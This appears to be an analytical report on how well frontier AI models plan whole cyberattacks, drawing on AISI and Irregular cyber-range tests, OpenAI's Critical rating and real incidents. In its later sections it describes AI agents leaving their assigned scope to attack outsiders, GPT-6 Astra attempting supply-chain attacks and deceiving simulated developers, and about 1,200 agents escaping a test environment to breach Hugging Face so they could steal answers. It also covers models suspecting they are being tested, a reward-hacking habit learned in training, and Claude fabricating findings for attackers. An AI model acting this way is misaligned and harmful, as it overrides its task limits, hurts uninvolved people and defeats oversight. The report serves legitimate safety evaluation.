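| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | Not stated | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not stated | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 | CAISI |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 for the best two results | 28.5 | CAISI |

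By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released models with private weights had finished the range. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

A long chain magnifies small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step about 96% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded about 98% of the time would finish six. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but they show how a modest improvement in keeping track of things could double the number of complete attacks. Average progress can also mislead, since Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average but finished once, while Opus 4.6 never did.

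When a model stalls, the cause is often unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the model may lack the skill for that step or be unable to sustain such a long task. In the same study, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. In a longer attack on a cyber range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. Since the two models performed similarly on short tasks, the length of the attack is a plausible reason for the difference. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

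Money is not much of an obstacle. According to the same study, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. For the strongest models, the token budget may no longer be the main constraint either. Although the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off before that limit, at a high average short of full completion. More tokens alone would probably not have made many of its failed attempts succeed.

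Success on this range did not immediately carry over to another. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, and got stuck in the office part of the network. The later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

"The Last Ones" also makes extraction easier than it would be in a real company. Its builders planned a route to the goal, so the facts a model needs are all there and fit together. AISI says its harder range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route.

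### Missing, misleading and lost information

Outside a test, an AI system may lack some of the facts its plan depends on. Missing source code is becoming less of a barrier, since GPT-6 Astra found one of its zero-days in Irregular's tests by analysing the components of a mobile device. Information about defenders is harder to get, because an intruder usually can't see what the security team sees. Irregular's single-task results are consistent with this: GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in both network attack and exploitation but 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular doesn't explain the lack of progress in evasion, and missing information is only one possible cause.

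Information can also be false. About 9% of Mythos Preview's highly rated findings were wrong, which is impressive for a search through huge amounts of code, but a plan that relies on one of those errors will fail. An attacker can test a doubtful finding by trying it out, but on a monitored network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The results on "The Last Ones" do not reflect this risk.

An attacking agent has to read what its target sends back to learn anything about it, so defenders can plant misleading information, including instructions that the agent may follow. In Heckel's 2024 tests, text planted on decoy machines could disrupt an agent's work. The models in that study are now more than two years old. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but they still have to read what the target sends back.

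Condensing can turn a correct fact into a false one. Suppose the plumber's letter said he had booked a boiler service for October, and the property manager wrote "boiler serviced in October" on her page. She has put the letter away and the page looks complete, so she has no reason to check until the heating fails. An agent that uses compaction runs the same risk each time it summarises. If it records a guess as a fact, the next summary will probably repeat the guess, and the text that showed the uncertainty is no longer in the agent's context.

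Larger budgets allow longer runs, which involve more rounds of summarising. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer attempts sometimes led to worse results. In their own medical test, some models replaced a good answer with a worse one. Neither finding concerns cyberattacks or isolates the effect of summaries, so it is unclear how often summarising errors ruin an attack. In "The Last Ones", a run that stops at step 19 because of a bad summary gets the same score as one that stops there because the step was too hard.

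## Refining a plan after failure

An attack that stalls halfway can still succeed if the agent refines its plan. *Refinement* means noticing that the plan has failed, finding out why, and changing it instead of repeating the step that failed.

Suppose two friends are carrying a piano up to a third-floor flat and it jams on the second landing. If one of them merely slipped, they can push again, which is *retrying*. If the banister is in the way, they can turn the piano on its end, which is *correcting an error* within the same plan. If the staircase is too narrow, they have to *abandon the strategy* and pay someone to bring the piano in through a window. The right response depends on why the piano jammed, and until somebody measures the stairs, they may spend an hour pushing a piano that can't fit and think they are being persistent.

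AI agents fail for different reasons. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) sorts 200 failed runs from penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. In some runs, the agent had chosen a workable approach but got a command wrong, and only needed to correct it. In others, it committed too early to one line of attack and missed easier ones.

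An agent often mistakes a failure for a success and stops looking for a better plan. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three penetration-testing systems on 20 tasks with publicly known flaws, using two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but when the researchers checked the records, only 69 of the runs had met the criteria.

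On everyday computer tasks such as browsing and editing spreadsheets, agents recover from about half their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 without help. In 172 of those recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error, and the problem went away as the agent continued. Recovery rates therefore overstate how often agents work out what went wrong.

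### The February 2026 finding

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that AI agents in its cyber tests typically showed "first-try success" but failed to fix their work or change strategy after an error. Its paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assessed 13 models available by the end of January 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the cyber tests were *capture-the-flag* tasks from CyBench, a public collection, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden text.

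There is little evidence for this claim. The researchers' summary of the capture-the-flag results omits the success rates and which of the 13 models attempted the tasks. CyBench had also been public since 2024, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data. Memorisation would produce much the same pattern, because a model that has memorised a solution succeeds at once, and one that has memorised it incorrectly has few other ways to solve the task.

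Liu and colleagues described a second test, in which ten models attacked 32 simulated environments with up to five tries at each. No model completed the hardest attack, which ran through two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but not the next one. Agents often failed to use what the first break-in had revealed or lost track of the overall goal. When the researchers mixed in machines without security flaws, many agents got stuck investigating them instead of moving on.

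In this test, the researchers stopped each attempt after 80 actions on the simplest tasks and 150 on the rest, which may have cut off some recoveries. They also wrote that no model had beaten the defended systems, but their results table shows three models scoring above zero on those systems.

Irregular found the same weakness with a much higher action limit, so short limits can't be the whole explanation. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026, the model could take up to 1,000 actions per run but completed none of the simulated operations. It consistently failed to adapt when its earlier assumptions proved wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the slightly older GPT-5.2-Codex also reports no completed operations.

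Later models have made this finding out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 operations at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and GPT-6 Astra has since completed 9 of 10. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three single tasks solved by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, that required it to adapt after its first approach failed.

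The operations are better evidence of refinement than capture-the-flag scores because, as Irregular points out, short tasks leave little room for errors to build up or for a strategy to reach a dead end. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an agent in a large simulated network has to backtrack and apply what it learned in one part of the network to another. Models have still improved greatly at AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. AISI says none could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at most of them.

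### Fast and slow feedback

An agent can refine a plan only if it can tell how the plan is going. Some results are clear within seconds, such as whether a password works or whether a program crashes.

Other results arrive late or are hard to interpret. If nothing happens after a break-in, the security team may have missed it, or may be watching quietly to learn what the intruder wants. If the team responds three days later, the intruder may not know which of 50 actions revealed the attack. Long-term access takes even longer to judge, since a foothold that works today may disappear when somebody replaces the machine next month.

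AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computation seems to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. It may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual compute budget. AISI still considers the reasons for these differences an open question.

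If feedback matters this much, the parts of strategy with quick, clear results should improve first. These include finding flaws, exploiting them, and choosing a different route when one is blocked. Staying hidden, anticipating defenders and keeping access for months should improve later. Irregular's results for four OpenAI models fit this prediction:

| Model | Operations completed at least once | Average success on operations | Average success on evasion tasks |
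|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | None | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 52% |

Irregular did not test all four models under identical conditions, and it later reported scores of 27% on operations and 51% on evasion for GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences of a few points mean little. But the success rate on operations rose from zero to more than half, while the rate on evasion hardly changed.

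Slow feedback is only one possible reason. Models may also lack information about defenders, or developers may have put less effort into evasion. The evasion tasks are also short, so they don't show how well a model would stay hidden for a month. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with defenders who react, which would provide better evidence. Irregular's simulated operations already include monitoring tools that respond to an attacker, but software that responds predictably is easier to learn from than a security team that chooses to keep quiet.

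### What extra attempts and computation buy

An AI system can improve on a failed plan within one attempt, from one attempt to the next, or through further training. The published evidence is strongest for improvement within an attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run, and repeated submissions improved results on all five of their main benchmarks, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions. They ran the experiment with and without telling the models whether each answer was correct. This feedback mattered most on a set of difficult academic questions and one of the two software benchmarks. To limit pointless retrying, the researchers ended a run once a separate model judged three answers in a row to be effectively the same.

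More computation also helps agents that keep working on a problem. AISI found that raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Eventually, the extra computation stops being worth its cost. AISI and Irregular measured the average cost per success on difficult cyber tasks. It was high with small budgets, because almost every attempt failed, but fell as budgets grew and then rose again. AISI's explanation for the rise is that the extra budget mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or gone down a fruitless path. An agent that could recognise these runs would save a lot of money by starting again.

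There is weak evidence that agents learn during an attempt. Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered from 76.0% of errors of a type they had already recovered from, and 47.5% of other errors. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but the difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent is more likely to have already fixed an error of an easy type.

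Starting again can help even when the agent learns nothing. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten. A result reported as "solved at least once" may therefore reflect many tries more than any ability to refine a plan. Repeated attempts are less likely to succeed in real attacks than this calculation suggests, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one harder. McFadyen and colleagues found that making several separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks in which the model's actions changed its surroundings, as they would in a break-in.

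To refine a plan between attempts, an agent has to carry something over from the earlier ones, and agents do this unreliably. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), which concerns general tasks, found that agents that had fixed a mistake avoided it 52.4% of the time when they next met the same task, and kept avoiding it through a third encounter 42.9% of the time. A method for retaining lessons raised these figures to 76.9% and 67.3%, which means much of the forgetting was avoidable. Progress can also remain in the target itself. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in.

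Further training changes the model, so an improvement can carry over to every later task. Its effect on refinement is hard to isolate because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. In one system that Yu and colleagues tested, the stronger model roughly halved the rate of repeated mistakes within a session. In AISI's tests, both of OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

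### Whether refinement is the last bottleneck

The evidence is mixed on whether the models that now recover from failures are dependable attackers, as they should be if refinement were the last thing holding AI systems back. GPT-6 Astra still failed about two in five of its attempts at Irregular's operations, but it succeeded every time on Zero Energy, which shows that it can be very reliable on a particular network with nobody defending it.

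AI systems have become much more persistent. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to achieve its first success, then another 12 to adapt to a better-protected release. This is good evidence of refinement over a long period, on a problem where the model could check its progress. But an intruder may also need to do nothing for a month, and a test that rewards the model for finishing gives it no reason to wait.

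The clearest remaining weakness is operational judgement, which includes knowing which targets to leave alone and when a further step isn't worth the risk. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear limitations in operational security and performed worse when it had to decide quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious failure in July 2026. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the task.

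Those agents were persistent and looked for other routes. AISI was not testing them for stealth, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden. But a plan that spreads to unrelated targets gives more people a chance to notice it. AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

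## Tests of whole attacks against defended networks

Few published tests require a model to plan a whole attack on a network that experts have tried to secure. The most demanding is Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

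The fictional company follows many standard security practices. It separates its corporate, management and research systems, gives its administrators a dedicated workstation, and runs software on its machines that looks for signs of an attack. The network is hardened but only partly defended, because no security team watches it or responds to attacks.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only an objective. They started on a machine that could reach the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

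### Why it matters that nobody planned a route

When a network is built as a hacking challenge, attackers can assume that a way in exists and that most of what they find was put there for a reason, so its features can hint at the solution. A real network also contains many files, accounts and machines, but nobody put them there as clues, and there may be no way in without outside expertise.

Earlier AISI ranges, including "The Last Ones", were more like escape rooms. An agent could get far by examining everything and investigating anything odd, and the range's builders had supplied part of any successful plan.

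The builders of Zero Energy deliberately left no such route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover an attack path by themselves in a network that has passed a security design review. An agent has to choose which parts of the network to spend hours on without knowing whether any of them will lead to a working attack. There is also no official solution that could have ended up in a model's training data.

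The drawback is that failures are harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The builders also can't easily judge the difficulty of a route they didn't plan. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but cannot quantify the difference.

### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

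| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, roughly a third of its typical time and cost. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

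Twelve successes out of twelve is an impressive result, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve it about once in every twenty such tests. More importantly, all 23 successes were against the same network. They are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably beat this network, but little evidence of how many others they could beat.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy despite having one of the best results on "The Last Ones". Its skill at following a planted route evidently did not carry over to a network without one. Zero Energy also has much stronger security, so the missing route may explain only part of the failure. AISI adds that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

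The Astra models' methods matter more to the question of strategy than their success rate. According to AISI, the models treated the range as an open research problem. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

This meets the definition of a novel strategy in at least one sense, because the models showed real adaptation to an unfamiliar target. Nobody gave them the plan, and AISI judged that they went beyond applying known techniques. But AISI compared them with what models had done in its own earlier ranges, so a plan that was new by that standard could still be familiar to the best human intruders.

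### How much the test's limits matter

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This was the right way to test what AI can devise, because a refusal would not have shown whether a model had the ability. But safeguards greatly affect who can use that ability. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company launched the model with tighter safeguards.

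Those safeguards are substantial but imperfect. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The model refused 91.5% of the prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse, so the other 8.5% would not all have succeeded in practice. An ordinary user of the public version could not expect to repeat AISI's result.

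The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. A typical run lasted 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days with GPT-6 Astra, and a security team would have had that long to notice the intruder.

The models' experimental approach might also have made them easier to catch. An agent that tests hypotheses on a live network has to try things that may not work, and some of them will look strange to anyone watching. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models could stay hidden, and the weak results on evasion in Irregular's tests are a reason to doubt that they could.

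The third main limit was a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from *assumed compromise*, as though an attacker already had a foothold. Real attackers also exploit configuration errors, but this one removed a stage that AISI had meant to test, so the results are poor evidence about breaking in from outside. In the next version, AISI will test an outside start and an existing foothold separately.

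The network also differed from a real one in several smaller ways. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the flaws that those updates fixed. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. This could make an attack harder or easier, because a larger and messier network offers more ways in but takes longer to understand.

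The objective was also narrow. AISI told the models which systems to take over, so they did not have to work out what was worth stealing from the company. Once they had control, they did not have to steal anything or cause damage.

The test may understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or help from a person might have improved them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

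Despite these caveats, the tests show that two AI models, starting from a position similar to an existing foothold, repeatedly found a way through a small, hardened network without human help. A typical run cost a few hundred dollars or less. The tests do not show that the models could enter such a network from outside, avoid a competent security team or choose a worthwhile target.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

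OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before AISI published these results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that recent internal tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical capability. This precautionary judgement justified stricter controls but did not mean that OpenAI had shown the model had Critical capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

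On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra meets the threshold. It released the model two days later. OpenAI did not say in the announcement or the system card whether it relied on the exploit condition or the strategy condition.

Its wording points clearly to the exploit condition. OpenAI's September announcement explained the rating in terms of finding unknown flaws in a wide range of secure systems and building working attacks on them, all without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, gives almost the same explanation but refers to "new ways to exploit them". Neither explanation mentions planning a whole attack from a broad goal.

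Most of the evidence also concerns flaws:

| Evidence | What the model received | Condition it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated tests | Known flaws, or software to examine | Exploit |
| OpenAI's expert-led assessments | A product and the goal of compromising it | Exploit |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | A security objective on a real product | Exploit |
| Irregular's simulated operations | An objective that takes many stages to reach | Strategy |
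| AISI's Zero Energy, published after the first rating | An objective in an unfamiliar network | Strategy |

One of the automated tests, Sandbox Bench, consists of 22 challenges based on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the flaws in the challenges were zero-days. According to OpenAI, Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. This is a large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws, but OpenAI had already chosen the software and isolated each challenge, so the models had no wider attack to plan.

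The expert-led assessments required more planning. Astra could use up to 64 *subagents*, helper agents that each work on part of a task. In the operating system assessment, it produced a working exploit within 12 hours. Dividing up a long search and deciding which discoveries to pursue is a kind of strategy, but only for researching a product the experts had already chosen.

Even the exploit condition involves some judgement, because it requires success on many hardened systems, and the system card describes expert-led successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite provides broader evidence. Success rates rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

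In one FrontierCyber success, Astra ran its own code through a common browser, but Irregular had turned off a layer of protection that normally contains such attacks. In an ordinary configuration, an attacker would have needed another flaw. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened ones. OpenAI's rating is still defensible because Astra found serious flaws in many real products, but it depends on how strictly one reads "hardened" and "many".

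The main evidence about strategy available in September was Irregular's set of simulated operations. Astra completed one that no earlier OpenAI model had. Scores on these operations do not measure originality, so they could not by themselves have shown that Astra met the strategy condition.

### Whether Zero Energy meets the strategy condition

According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support the Critical rating, and specifically the strategy condition, because both Astra models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target after being given a high-level goal. This is the strongest published support for that condition, and it comes from outside OpenAI.

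The evidence fits some parts of the condition better than others. The models worked without human help, and nobody had planned their route. The network was hardened by most reasonable standards, although some protections were missing. The evidence is weakest on "end-to-end", which normally means from the first approach to the final result. The configuration error let the models skip much of the break-in, and the test stopped once they had control, before any theft or disruption.

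What counts as a "high-level goal" is also debatable. "Take administrative control of these systems" leaves the method entirely open, but it is much more specific than "obtain this company's research", because the person giving the instruction has already decided what kind of access is worth having. AISI's conclusion is reasonable if the condition mainly concerns devising a route. On a strict reading, the models have shown only that they can plan the long middle part of an attack, which is probably the hardest part to plan in advance.

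OpenAI has since extended the Critical rating to both GPT-6.2 models in its system card of 17 November, according to Thesis9. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so evidence about a whole attack on a hardened network already existed by then. AISI supports the rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also has a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Only a smaller group of approved security users can access it, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. The Critical rating describes what a model can do, not how much of that ability a particular customer can use. AISI's tests without safeguards are probably a better guide to the version with fewer refusals than to the public one, although neither is the same as the model AISI tested.

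### Attack routes outside the assigned scope

A model may also show its ability to devise plans by choosing one that nobody wanted. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested how the model would behave if it could reach its goal by attacking outsiders. AI agents had already attacked outsiders for this reason in real incidents, including one during AISI's testing.

In the new test, AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had apparently failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system or person.

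In some runs, Astra left its assigned target and attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that it depends on. This included deceiving simulated software developers. AISI found this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

Suppose a teacher sets a class a hard crossword, and one pupil gets the answers by befriending the person who compiled it. The teacher didn't suggest this, and the exercise wasn't meant to test it. The pupil must have noticed that somebody had the answers and thought of a way to get them. This is bad behaviour, but it is also evidence of planning. In one respect it is better evidence than a completed crossword, because the pupil came up with the plan instead of working through a task the teacher had set.

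The same reasoning applies to Astra. Its instructions gave it a target, and going through outside developers was another way to reach it. Astra also seems to have considered the choice. In a subset of runs where this behaviour was more likely, AISI found that Astra always thought about the limits of its task. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

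This is stronger evidence of autonomy than of novelty. Supply-chain attacks are a well-known method, and AISI based the test on earlier incidents in which models had used them. Astra chose the approach without being told to, but may have learned it from its training data. The simulation also limits what the test can show about skill, because a language model playing a developer may be easier to fool than a real developer.

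Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed inaccuracies. If it attacked outsiders only when it correctly concluded that they weren't real, the results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. In September, AISI was still investigating how much these suspicions affected Astra.

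AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block them to see what the model would attempt on its own.

OpenAI's own tests seemed to show the opposite. They gave the models extremely difficult or impossible tasks, with a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach that target in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

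Both results can be right, because the tests gave different opportunities to misbehave and a model may stay within one boundary but cross another. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, so suspicion of the test may have contributed to its good behaviour. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

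Both tests measure how often Astra acts on an unrequested route, but they don't directly measure how often it can think of one. The drop from 60 such runs to two after AISI ruled out internet access is therefore better evidence that Astra follows clear instructions than that it no longer thought of the alternative.

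## What has been seen in real attacks

After a real attack, investigators have to work out who chose the goal, who made the plan and whether any of it was new, whereas researchers who run a test know what they told the model to do. Among the incidents made public by December 2026, the clearest example of a plan made by AI is an intrusion that nobody ordered. AI often did most of the work in the attacks that people ordered, but there is little evidence that it devised the strategy.

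### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

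People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to get further into a network, and which data to take. Between those decisions, Claude explored networks, found flaws, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

This estimate measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much it decided. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person's part was short, but it determined whether the attack went ahead. Claude did make many smaller choices, such as where to try each stolen password, so the campaign fits the third of the four levels of AI involvement, in which AI runs most of an operation under human direction.

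It is unclear how much of the plan between those human decisions came from Claude. The group had built software that ran many instances of Claude at once. Anthropic says at one point that Claude divided the attack into tasks, but it also calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose logic moved the attack from one phase to the next. If the second description is more accurate, people had written much of the plan into the software before the campaign began.

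The methods were mostly familiar. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and the software it wrote connected those tools to Claude without adding new capabilities. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

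Some outside researchers doubted the account. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of the tools.

The account is also hard to check. Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could search for and no evidence for attributing the attack to China. Its main published argument for Claude's autonomy is the pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second. No person could direct each step at that speed, but ordinary scripts can also run that fast. Anthropic presumably has better evidence in its records of what the group asked Claude to do. The company also has a commercial interest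 in the conclusion, since its report recommends AI, including Claude, for defence.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its systems "end to end". It had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model had produced them. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

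The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents taking a cybersecurity test gain control of a service inside OpenAI's research environment |
| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and blocks the route the agents used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start reaching the internet through a different flaw |
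| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was not supposed to give them internet access. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and then looked for ways to get them, which OpenAI had not intended.

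An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. OpenAI says that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, which rules out Astra. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate run in which another internal model, from Astra's family, used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. This happened on 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. OpenAI says this model was distinct from Astra and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

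The agents formed the plan themselves. People had given them a set of test problems, but the agents decided to steal the answers, chose Hugging Face as the target and found the way in. AISI gave the models in Zero Energy less choice, because it told them which systems to take over. The agents also refined their approach, finding a new way onto the internet one day after testing resumed. Once they could run code on one part of Hugging Face's systems, they gained administrative access to several others in less than 13 hours.

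No single agent planned the whole intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated without authorisation between 7 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents shared their findings on an improvised message board, and others built on them. The plan therefore grew over several days.

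Some of this behaviour came from training. OpenAI found that it had inadvertently rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and getting answers in unintended ways. As early as 13 May, an agent in a training run had looked on Hugging Face for a file it couldn't find elsewhere. The July agents may therefore have relied on learned habits as well as invention. But nobody had given them a plan for breaking into Hugging Face, so their strategy still counts as novel if novelty is judged by where the plan came from.

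The intrusion's strategy was new mainly in how the agents combined methods and adapted them to an unfamiliar target. They found several previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI describes one episode as a "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools". But they also relied heavily on login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI concludes that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and there is no sign that these agents invented a new kind of attack.

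OpenAI says the agents succeeded against hardened systems, which is debatable given the exposed login details. Hugging Face did have defenses, and its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company later improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response to this weekend intrusion was slower.

The test gave the agents an unusual reason to cheat. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products.

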